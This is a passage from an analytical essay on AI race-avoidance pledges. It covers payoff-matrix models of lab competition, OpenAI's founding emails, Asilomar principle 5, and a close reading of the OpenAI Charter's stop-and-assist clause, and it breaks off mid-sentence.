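# Race-avoidance commitments in the Asilomar AI Principles and the OpenAI Charter

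## Why AI laboratories began promising not to race, 2014 to 2016

In January 2017 AI researchers and laboratory leaders endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 statements about how people should develop artificial intelligence. The fifth is that teams building AI systems should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, went further in April 2018, when it published a Charter pledging to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that came close to artificial general intelligence first. Both promises were voluntary. They were responses to a fear some people in the field had held for years that laboratories trying to beat one another would skip the work of making their systems safe.

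Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary. OpenAI's Charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Narrow AI does one job, such as recognising speech or flagging fraudulent payments. A system that could do most jobs would be very valuable to whoever had it first, but could do great harm if it worked badly.

A race is a contest between AI developers in which each gains by being first and so has a reason to spend less time on safety. The concern is this effect on safety, not competition itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, points out that a price war hurts the companies in it but helps their customers. Skimping on safety is different because some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, as when a car with bad brakes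 endangers pedestrians. OpenAI's plain-language companion piece, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives an invented example in which a company ships an image-recognition model, knowing that its engineers have not properly tested it in the real world, because it fears that a competitor will reach the market first.

### Two laboratories, careful or in a hurry

Suppose laboratories A and B are building the same kind of system. Each can do all the safety work, or hurry and skip some of it. The table gives two versions of their payoffs, with A's listed first. The numbers are made up, and higher is better.

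| What they do | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A hurries, B is careful | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| A is careful, B hurries | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both hurry | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to hurry or be careful. If B is careful, A gets 4 points by hurrying and 3 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by being careful. A should therefore hurry whatever B does, and B should reason the same way, so they get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Promising to be careful does not help, because even if A is certain that B will keep its word, A still does better by breaking its own. The promise needs enforcement, such as a penalty of more than one point for hurrying, which would make being careful the better choice in every case.

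The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. Here being careful pays whenever the other laboratory is careful (4 against 3), and hurrying pays only if the other hurries (2 against 1). One could get from the first game to this one if, say, a failure by one company turned the public against the whole industry, so that sneaking ahead was worth less. Now everything depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will be careful. Askell and colleagues set out the general comparison, and with these numbers A should be careful when

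4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which comes to *p* > ½. A believable promise from B can push *p* over that line without any penalty at all. The same sum for the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves hurrying exactly one point ahead at every value of *p*.

It is unclear which game AI developers are playing. Askell and colleagues leave open whether an AI race would produce this sort of problem and how bad it would be. They note that a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can resemble a Stag Hunt, since a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later, but that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round. That is a problem for any promise about AGI, which has to hold in what may be the last round, when the threat of retaliation deters much less.

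A second complication is that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is being careful. In the paper, "cooperation" means maintaining an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else. OpenAI's pledge to stop competing altogether was a much larger concession.

Concern about an AI race predates both the Asilomar AI Principles and the OpenAI Charter. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled a race among any number of teams. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. That team succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity towards each other ranges from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a team considers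 a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

Under their formulas, if enmity is 1 and skill varies over the same range as safety, two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 percent, and halving the enmity lowers it to 60 percent. If the two teams in the first case learn how skilled they are, their chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent.

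This toy model has no regulators or customers, and the first AI determines the whole outcome. Armstrong and colleagues used it to suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims and encouraging groups to merge so that fewer teams would compete. OpenAI's 2018 pledge to join forces with a rival was the same type of remedy, whether or not its drafters had the report in mind.

### DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

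Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010, hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers in one place as a single team, on the model of the Manhattan Project, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*. But DeepMind was short of money. Elon Musk, an early investor, tried to buy it, but Hassabis chose Google instead, mainly because Google could supply the computing power. Google confirmed the purchase in January 2014 without giving a price. AFP's report, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), cited estimates of $400 million to $500 million, while *DeepMind and Google*, a later profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, put the price at $600 million.

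OpenAI began as a reaction to that sale. Much of the evidence is in its founders' emails, which were released through Musk's later lawsuit against the company and in OpenAI's blog posts. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, collects them. Both parties had reasons to be selective about what they released, and some passages remain blacked out. But ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the lawsuit as centering on a struggle over who would run OpenAI, and the remarks about DeepMind come from several founders and agree with one another.

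On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. A month later he described the project's mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

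A pessimist would draw Altman's argument from the payoff table, because someone who puts *p* close to zero should not hold back in either game. Entering a race does not have to mean cutting corners, and Altman plainly meant to be careful, but he was still proposing to add another team.

OpenAI's public announcement was gentler and did not name Google. Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Musk in November 2015 that he hoped the group would enter the field as a neutral party and shift the conversation towards humanity winning instead of any one company. Musk liked the draft announcement but wanted a much bigger sum in it than $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December as a nonprofit with $1 billion in commitments, free to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". It also looked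 forward to AI being as widely distributed "as is possible safely", according to *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the copy that the Future of Life Institute posted that day. The phrase on OpenAI's own site is now just "as possible".

That same morning Altman had warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and asked to raise salaries in response. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows Brockman confirming two months later that everyone on the founding team got an extra $100,000 the day after the launch. By February 2016 Musk was writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped". He wanted a high sense of urgency and a notable result within six to nine months.

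By OpenAI's account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing. That July, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, listed what being "in the business of building safe AGI" required, and his list reads more like a competitor's plan than a neutral party's. OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year, go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up.

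In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed getting national governments to fund the laboratory by playing them off against each other, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, recalled that Brockman's aim was to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma" in which not paying would feel dangerous. Brockman has said he was not serious. The executives dropped the idea after several employees talked of quitting.

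The founders feared domination by DeepMind more than carelessness. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure he wanted for a new for-profit company could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis might create one. In the 2013 model, this fear corresponds to enmity close to 1, the belief that a rival's success would be about as bad as a catastrophe. Whether or not the belief is correct, a laboratory that holds it has a strong reason to take risks to win, and would find it very hard to call the rival "value-aligned", as the Charter's pledge would require.

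The founders saw the danger of a race. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email he set out a plan to build custom hardware and a massive data centre, and to grow from about 40 people at the beginning of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter two months later.

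### A contract, a conditional pledge and a principle

Promises not to race have come in three forms, which differ in who can do anything about a breach.

The earliest of these promises was the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract that Google and DeepMind signed before Google bought DeepMind. According to 9to5Google, citing the *1843* profile, the agreement was meant to prevent Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology unilaterally and to give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. A contract can work even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other party can go to court and make a breach expensive. But usually only the parties can do that, and outsiders may never learn what the parties are doing. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the ethics board or whether it had ever met, according to a newspaper report that the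 Oxford Martin School reproduced.

In a conditional pledge, one organisation announces what it will do if a certain thing happens. OpenAI's promise to stop and assist is the main example. Such a pledge is specific enough for the public to notice a breach, provided people can agree on whether the condition has been met, but the organisation that made the pledge normally decides that. Its rivals have signed nothing, so they have no obvious right to demand that it keep the pledge. An organisation can strengthen a pledge by writing it into contracts. In 2019, OpenAI had investors and employees sign agreements that its duty to the Charter came before their financial stakes.

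A general principle is looser. It describes how everyone ought to behave, but no event triggers it and no particular person owes anything to anyone. Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI's founders vowed not to put speed above safety. That vow was a general principle, as is the race-avoidance principle from Asilomar. Such a principle adds no penalty for hurrying, so it cannot stop two laboratories in a Prisoner's Dilemma from racing. It might be enough in a Stag Hunt, if each laboratory's leaders saw the others endorse it and believed them.

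## The Asilomar race-avoidance principle of 2017

The Asilomar AI Principles came out of Beneficial AI 2017, a conference the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar, on the California coast, from 5 to 8 January 2017. The Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from new technology. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, published the programme and the names of about 150 attendees. They included Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Altman, Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu. Musk, one of the sponsors, also attended, as did Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, whose race model was published in 2013.

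### Drafts, lunch tables and a 90 percent vote

Before the conference, the organisers read reports on AI's opportunities and threats and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage the technology. They looked for overlaps, reduced the list to a set of principles, surveyed the expected attendees and revised the set heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list, wrote several new principles, improved others and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90 percent of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

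The 90% approval threshold was high, and it favoured wording that hardly anyone objected to. If all of the roughly 150 people voted, 16 objectors could block a principle. Wording that would have constrained the leading laboratories probably had little chance of passing.

*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), an attendee's account on the blog Slate Star Codex, calls most of the draft principles "generic platitudes", such as that AI's benefits should go to everybody. At the blogger's lunch table, a philosophy professor led the discussion and brought everyone round to an answer that seemed obviously correct in hindsight. At other tables people rolled their eyes or, according to the blogger's girlfriend, "did everything short of come to blows". The conference had a policy against reporting who said what, and the account does not mention any argument over the race-avoidance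 principle in particular.

The Future of Life Institute put the list online for anyone to sign. Its *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names signatories including Hassabis, Jeff Dean of Google Brain, Tom Gruber of Apple and Musk, who was co-chair of OpenAI when the principles came out. The Institute also claimed the support of research leaders at Facebook and OpenAI. Altman, Sutskever and Amodei attended the conference, but none of them is among the signatories the Institute highlighted in 2018. By 2023, 5,720 people had signed, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers.

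The signatures were personal, so Hassabis did not commit DeepMind or its owner, Google, by signing. People also signed the list as a whole, whatever they thought of particular items. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and then told the Institute that principle 19, against assuming upper limits on what AI will be able to do, "bothers me". He saw it as a distraction from nearer problems such as job losses. A signature is therefore decent evidence that someone could accept principle 5, but much weaker evidence that they would sacrifice anything for it.

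### Principle 5, word by word

Principle 5 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), headed "Race Avoidance", reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

"Teams" is vague and could mean a handful of researchers, a whole company or a government project. Executives are usually the ones who can postpone a launch, and it is not clear that they belong to the team. "Developing AI systems" covers the entire field, including people who write spam filters. The organisers listed the principle under research issues and put superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and catastrophic risk in a separate section on longer-term issues.

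The drafters chose "should" for the race-avoidance principle, though they wrote "must" in three of the 23 principles. Those three require that applying AI to personal data not unreasonably curtail liberty, that people plan for catastrophic risks, and that systems that improve or copy themselves be controlled.

"Actively cooperate" is the principle's most demanding phrase. A laboratory that does all of its own safety testing alone has cut no corners, but it has not cooperated with anyone. Cooperation needs a willing partner, and the principle gives no guidance on what a careful team should do if its rival refuses, which is the hard case in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

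The rest of the sentence is narrower than its heading, because it covers only corner-cutting. A team that does all its safety work can still race as hard as it likes. Askell and colleagues used "cooperation" in a similarly limited sense two years later. The principle also depends on there being agreed safety standards. Suppose laboratory A hears that laboratory B will launch next month, and shortens its testing from six weeks to three. If an agreed standard required six weeks, A has cut a corner. Without such a standard, A can reply that three weeks was enough, and B cannot use principle 5 to show otherwise.

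The drafters also did not specify a level of capability at which the duty to cooperate begins, an arrangement for sharing test results, or an amount of time or money that a team should be ready to lose. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause of 2018 at least had a triggering condition.

Principle 5, on race avoidance, is easy to confuse with Principle 4, on research culture, which calls for cooperation, trust and transparency among AI researchers and developers. Conn (2017) notes in *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* that Principle 4 doesn't distinguish between working together on safety and working together on AI itself, so readers can interpret it very broadly. Principle 5 is meant only to protect safety work. The two are still closely related, and Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who signed the list, said he would group race avoidance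 with research culture.

Principle 18, "AI Arms Race", is about weapons: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It concerns armed forces acquiring machines that can choose and kill targets. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, pointed out to the Institute that this race was already under way and that the weapons would run on "stupid AI", unable to tell combatants from civilians. The principle does not cover a laboratory that rushes a chatbot to market, and it applies even to weapons that an army has tested with great care.

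### Hassabis, Bostrom and Musk on the race

On 7 January Hassabis described the problem in nearly the same terms as principle 5, during a panel on superintelligence with Musk, Bostrom and six others. His words come from a partial transcript in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*. The association was campaigning for such governance, and its transcript is full of typing errors, so the wording may not be exact.

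Hassabis named coordination as a core challenge, along with avoiding "this sort of harmful race to the finish, where corner cutting starts happening". He explained that safety would suffer in such a race because it adds nothing to an AI's capability and may even hold it back. He thought it would be good if the most capable developers agreed on safety procedures, or perhaps agreed that they needed to verify their systems and that this would take three years. He expected coordination to be hard once national governments were involved.

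His suggestion went well beyond the text he signed. He specified who would act (the leading developers), what they would do and roughly how long it would take.

Bostrom was less hopeful about slowing down. He said the advantages of being first were so large that he could imagine a slow transition only if a single project was in a position to stop and think. He suggested that the best chance might be to ensure that whoever got there first had enough of a lead to slow down for a few months. This advice is in tension with principle 5, because a laboratory that believed him could take it as a reason to race now to build that lead.

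The transcript ends with an unattributed plea for government regulators. The speaker is almost certainly Musk, since he mentions dealing with the car industry's regulators all the time. He called regulators "a bit of a buzz kill" but thought AI would need them because it was a public risk, like aircraft, drugs and food.

Slate Star Codex reports that some of the lawyers and political scientists at Asilomar were also thinking about AI arms races. The blogger expected two closely matched teams to skip safety testing, and concluded that countries needed domestic regulation and international cooperation. Principle 5 relies on voluntary cooperation both within and between countries. The blogger added that most attendees were American or European and realised they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers.

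### The interviews of August 2017

Seven months after the conference, the Institute published an article on principle 5 as part of a series on all 23. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) began with the problem that companies have to compete to survive. She quoted a recent remark by Musk, who had signed the principle that same year, that if a company's competitor is racing towards AI and the company is not, "they will crush you". He was describing the outcome in the payoff table for a careful laboratory whose rival hurries.

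Her interviewees all liked the idea of cooperation and mostly worried about how to achieve it. Susan Craw, an AI professor, thought it would be difficult to police "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle". Susan Schneider, a philosopher, expected trouble from countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy. Lin said a shared culture had to come first, and he did not think AI had one. In a longer conversation in April, he had compared AI with medicine and law, which require training and licences and have codes of ethics. Anyone who can program can work in AI, so it is hard to say whom a professional code would cover.

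Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, said that cutting corners on safety was "really just an act of selfishness", and that the only reason to race at safety's expense was a belief that the benefits would go disproportionately to oneself. That explanation fits a company chasing profit better than it fits OpenAI's founders, who feared DeepMind. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of the AI company GoodAI, wrote that a race may develop whatever the actors' motives, including a wish to help humanity as fast as possible. If they are right, appeals to conscience will not do much, because the people racing may already believe they are doing the right thing.

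John Havens, who ran an AI ethics programme at the engineering body IEEE, tried to change the incentives instead. He argued that a company which skips safety work is also "cutting innovation", because careful work on how a system will affect its users leads to better products and more trust. If so, a company gains more from being careful than it would in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the game looks more like a Stag Hunt. But Havens gave no figures or examples, and a better product may not help a company much if a rival has already taken the market.

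Conn ended with questions that nobody in the article had answered. She asked how teams could check one another's safety procedures without giving away trade secrets, and she asked about companies outside the West. The Partnership on AI, an industry body she saw as a hopeful sign, consisted mainly of Western organisations.

### Two resolutions in California

The California legislature gave the principles their best-known official endorsement. Assemblyman Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution supporting them, ACR 215, on 5 April 2018, the month OpenAI published its Charter. The resolution had 73 sponsors. The Assembly adopted it on 25 June, and the Senate adopted it by 39 votes to 0 on 30 August, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018).

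With this resolution, the legislature expressed support for all 23 principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy, but imposed no requirements. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the principles were not enforceable, but called the vote historic. Its policy lead, Jessica Cussins, said that AI needed new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". Kiley said that endorsing the principles would help reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI. A legislator can want both, but if Kiley could support a race-avoidance principle as a way to keep his state ahead, the endorsement probably did not require him to give up much.

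Five years later the legislature tried and failed to repeat the endorsement. The history in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) shows that the Assembly adopted a virtually identical resolution by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023. Nine days later the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee, where it stayed until it lapsed. AGORA's database entry, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024, but the legislative history contains no Senate vote. Nobody had registered support for the resolution or opposition to it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the sponsor conceded that the principles are not legally binding.

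Another California resolution of 2023 went further and urged the federal government to impose a moratorium of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its drafters cited principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with proper care, as that spring's open letter calling for a pause had done, and complained that such planning was not happening. Legislators had readily accepted the principles when they had no practical consequences, but CalMatters (2023) lists this resolution as failed, with a referral to committee on 11 May as the last step.

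### Platitudes or shared expectations

The obvious criticism is that a principle that imposes no duties changes nothing. Havens came close to this when he said that he loved the sentiment of principle 4, but that the next sentence should be "Give me a next step to make that happen." Lin thought norms were "much better than nothing", but he told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that if they were the primary line of defence "we're going to be in for a rough ride". A reader of Slate Star Codex compared the conference with the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists had agreed to ban particular experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning genes for toxins. The reader was pleased that the 2017 conference had banned nothing, because he or she thought the biologists had only delayed progress.

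Greene agreed that the principles were not legally binding, but replied that they were there to build a shared understanding and a set of norms "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". The blogger thought the conference as a whole had done a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone valued research on keeping AI's goals in line with people's. He added drily that this was "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

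In the earlier Stag Hunt, common knowledge of that kind would be enough if it lifted *p*, laboratory A's estimate of the chance that B will be careful, above one half. The question is how far B's signature ought to move *p*. Suppose that A starts at 0.4, and thinks that a careful laboratory would sign with probability 0.95 and a hurrying one with probability 0.9, since signing is free and looks good. After B signs, Bayes' rule gives

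*p* = (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.41,

and A should still hurry. If signing cost enough that only 30 percent of hurrying laboratories would do it, the same sum would give about 0.68, and A should be careful. These numbers are invented, but the point holds generally: a promise that anyone would make tells others very little about the person making it.

Greene could fairly answer that he meant changing people's minds, not revealing what they already think. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, suggested how this might work. Skilled AI researchers were so sought after that they could make strong demands of their employers, including about which projects to take on, and researchers with a sense of responsibility could hold companies to good norms. OpenAI employees applied this sort of pressure when their talk of quitting ended the company's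 idea of playing governments off against each other, though nothing suggests that they had the Asilomar principles in mind.

Greene's timing is harder to defend, because by January 2017 two of the laboratories at the conference already had strong incentives to race. Musk's anxious emails about DeepMind from early 2016 do not show that anyone was skipping safety work. But the quiet period in which Greene hoped to establish norms was over, at least in how OpenAI saw DeepMind.

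GoodAI and a partner institute followed up on the theme with a workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017 about avoiding the pitfalls of an AI race. They also planned a public contest for solutions, to open the following January. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, took part in the workshop. The group asked whether a race was a bad thing, and Rosa and colleagues reported that they would look for a new title for the contest because they wanted to guide or manage the race rather than avoid it. This work was useful, but no laboratory held anything back as a result.

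There is no known example of a signatory delaying a release, sharing a safety method or turning down a project and citing principle 5 as the reason. The principle may still have influenced signatories, since such decisions can be private and people can act on a norm without citing it.

Hassabis continued to worry about an AI race. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe, and that rules work only if most nations agree to them. In June 2026, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he spoke of "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, worried about a race to the bottom among the top laboratories, including his own, and asked for "smart regulation". The conference's organisers had also begun calling for legislation by then. In February 2026, Max Tegmark, the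 physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, responded to an ultimatum from the US Department of War by arguing that people's safety should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers should write the limits into law.

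## The OpenAI Charter of 2018 and its stop-and-assist clause

The OpenAI Charter is much more specific than the Asilomar principles, perhaps because OpenAI needed only its own agreement on the wording, while the Asilomar organisers needed 90 percent of a conference to accept theirs. The Charter is about a page long and has four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. The stop-and-assist clause comes under long-term safety, and its central pledge is one 25-word sentence.

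### Two years of strategy and a 51-minute reply

OpenAI listed no authors for the Charter. It described the document as the strategy it had refined over the previous two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation, but did not name them.

The emails from Musk's lawsuit show only the end of the Charter's drafting. On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk the full text, said OpenAI planned to release it the following week, and asked for his thoughts. Musk, who had left the board in February, replied 51 minutes later, "Sounds fine". The draft in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is almost word for word the Charter that OpenAI published. OpenAI changed little more than hyphens and a numeral in the stop-and-assist clause, so any dispute over the wording had ended by the time Altman sent the draft.

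In an important late change, OpenAI dropped the word "creative" from the draft's definition of AGI, which had been systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable "creative work". A system that wrote software and designed buildings better than people, but could not run a warehouse, might have counted as AGI under the draft but not under the final text. Because the clause depends on a rival being close to AGI, the edit changed the point at which OpenAI would have to stop competing and assist that rival.

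Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic, is the person most closely associated with the clause. Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation of April 2026 drew on more than 200 pages of his notes from his time at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, the notes show that he advocated a "merge and assist" clause for the Charter, and that it was his top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, which ended with Microsoft holding a veto over any such merger. Amodei has an obvious interest in how people tell this history, though he wrote the notes before he ran a competing company. The notes are good evidence that he wanted the clause, but they do not establish that he wrote it.

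After Musk left, Altman stepped into the leadership gap, and he and Amodei agreed that employees lacked faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders, according to the newspaper To Vima. Amodei had also considered quitting over Brockman's idea of selling AGI to rival governments to raise money, which he saw as tantamount to treason. So OpenAI's leaders had not agreed on who should have AGI when they promised in the Charter to help a value-aligned, safety-conscious project build it.

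OpenAI soon used the Charter to show that it was a responsible company. On 18 April 2018 Jack Clark, then its strategy and communications director, testified before a House of Representatives subcommittee and enclosed the full text. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) said that the Charter "commits our own organization" to a set of principles, and urged that it become easier and more acceptable for private companies to make public commitments. He thought that norms agreed in advance could become templates for law. As evidence that norms work, he pointed out that when researchers exposed biases in AI systems, the operators usually made substantive changes. But outsiders can find and publicise bias much more easily than they can police a pledge that depends on how near a rival is to AGI.

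### The clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI made the pledge because it feared that the late stage of AGI development could turn into "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The pledge applied only to that stage and did not limit competition for staff, chips or results before then. OpenAI did not define the late stage or adequate precautions. On a plain reading, though, OpenAI could not refuse to help a rival by arguing that there was still plenty of time for safety precautions, because the fear of a race was the reason for the pledge and not one of its conditions.

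The rival has to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", so OpenAI would not help just anyone who was winning. The Charter defines neither term. "Value-aligned" could mean sharing OpenAI's values, or humanity's, or simply wanting AGI to benefit everyone. "Safety-conscious" is weaker than "safe", and a laboratory whose leaders sincerely worry about safety could qualify while doing poor safety work. OpenAI would presumably be the judge, though it probably could not see the competitor's test results or security. It would also have a motive to judge harshly, because it could keep racing any competitor it judged unqualified.

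OpenAI promised to stop racing only against rivals that were already being careful. This limit is defensible, because helping a reckless laboratory to build AGI could be worse than racing it. But it leaves out careless rivals, which put the most pressure on a laboratory to cut corners.

A "project" could be a company, a university group, a government programme or one division of Google, and nothing in the clause restricts it to the United States. In his testimony, Clark presented his policy proposals as a way to let the US lead the development of AI, though the same document included a promise to assist a qualifying project anywhere. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have helped a Chinese laboratory, or been allowed to.

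"Comes close to building AGI" is a matter of degree, and the definition of AGI makes it harder to measure. Someone would have to decide whether "most economically valuable work" means most jobs, most hours or most wages, and then judge how far a rival's unfinished system was from doing it. OpenAI's own expectations were unstable, which made them a poor basis for deciding to stop competing. On 23 April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about the laboratory, wrote to him that a sharp improvement in its bot for the video game Dota was apparently making people there worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

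The Charter uses the strong verb "commit" for OpenAI's duty to "stop competing with and start assisting" the other project. These are separate actions, so OpenAI could not satisfy the pledge by sending a rival useful code while continuing to race it. The Charter does not specify how much help OpenAI would owe, for how long, or what would happen if the rival did not want any.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust*, examined what assistance might involve. OpenAI could work with the leader through a merger, a joint venture or joint research, or it could act alone by slowing its own development, letting researchers go, or moving them to safety or applied research. Acting alone would end the competition, but it would hardly count as assistance unless the researchers OpenAI let go joined the leader.

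OpenAI's own paraphrases of the clause vary just as widely. In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI's new for-profit company. The draft described OpenAI as "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization" even if its investors got less money or none. OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause as a commitment to assist others "to advance safety instead of racing with them". A merger could mean handing over the staff, computers and models, whereas assistance with safety could mean lending a few specialists.

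OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements". That is sensible up to a point, since nobody in 2018 could have known who the rival would be or what it would need. But it means that two competitors would have to negotiate an unusual deal, which competition authorities might well want to examine, in what could be the last two years before AGI. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would stop competing as soon as the rival qualified or only after they had signed an agreement. In the second case, OpenAI could keep racing for as long as the talks lasted.

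Finally, OpenAI gave an example in the clause of what "might be" a typical trigger: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is the only number in the clause, and it gives a rough idea of the scale. OpenAI did not mean to step aside for a project with a long shot at AGI, or one that would probably succeed in ten years. But the words "might be" make the condition an illustration and not a threshold, and the Charter puts it in quotation marks, as if it were sample wording for a future contract. A project with a 45 percent chance of success in two years and a 90 percent chance in three would fall short of the example, and OpenAI could argue either way about whether it was close to building AGI.

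About eight days after OpenAI tied its biggest promise to a forecast of a competitor's progress, Clark, representing OpenAI, told Congress that nobody could make such forecasts well because "we currently lack a bunch of the basic inputs" for measuring AI and predicting how it would develop. Makers of self-driving cars, for instance, kept their performance figures secret. He wanted a government agency, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to do the measuring.

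The Charter does not assign the decision to anyone, whether the chief executive, the board or an outside panel. Hua and Belfield call the clause a public, unilateral statement, which leaves the decision with OpenAI. OpenAI could also revise the text at any time, and in effect did so with its April 2026 principles, which no longer include the pledge, according to Euronews (2026). Employees had some reason to take the Charter seriously. The Next Web (2020), summarising an article by Karen Hao, reported that OpenAI tied their pay to how well they adhered to it, and that Brockman recited it "like scripture". But an ordinary researcher could not make the company stop competing.

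### Three laboratories at 60 percent

The remaining phrase, "before we do", is the hardest to interpret. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals each have a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, everyone agrees on those figures, and both rivals are value-aligned and safety-conscious. Both rivals then meet the example trigger, and whether OpenAI has to stop competing depends entirely on what it meant by "before we do".

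Grammatically, "do" could stand for "come close" or for "build AGI". Read more loosely, the whole phrase might mean that the rival is ahead. The table shows whether OpenAI would have to step aside on each reading, with both rivals at 60 percent throughout.

| A rival comes close... | OpenAI at 40% | OpenAI at 60% | OpenAI at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| before OpenAI comes close | Yes | Only if a rival passed 50% first | Only if a rival passed 50% first |
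| before OpenAI builds AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| and is ahead of OpenAI | Yes | No | No |

All the readings agree when OpenAI is clearly behind, but they differ in a close race, which is the situation the clause was meant for. If "do" means "build AGI", OpenAI must step aside even when it is well ahead, which is hard to believe its leaders intended. If "do" means "come close", the answer could depend on whether a rival passed 50 percent in March and OpenAI in May, and no one can date that to the month. If the rival has to be ahead, OpenAI has no obligation in a tie, and it can avoid the obligation by believing that it is level, which companies seldom find hard to believe about themselves.

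"Success" is ambiguous too. If the three laboratories' chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them builds AGI within two years is

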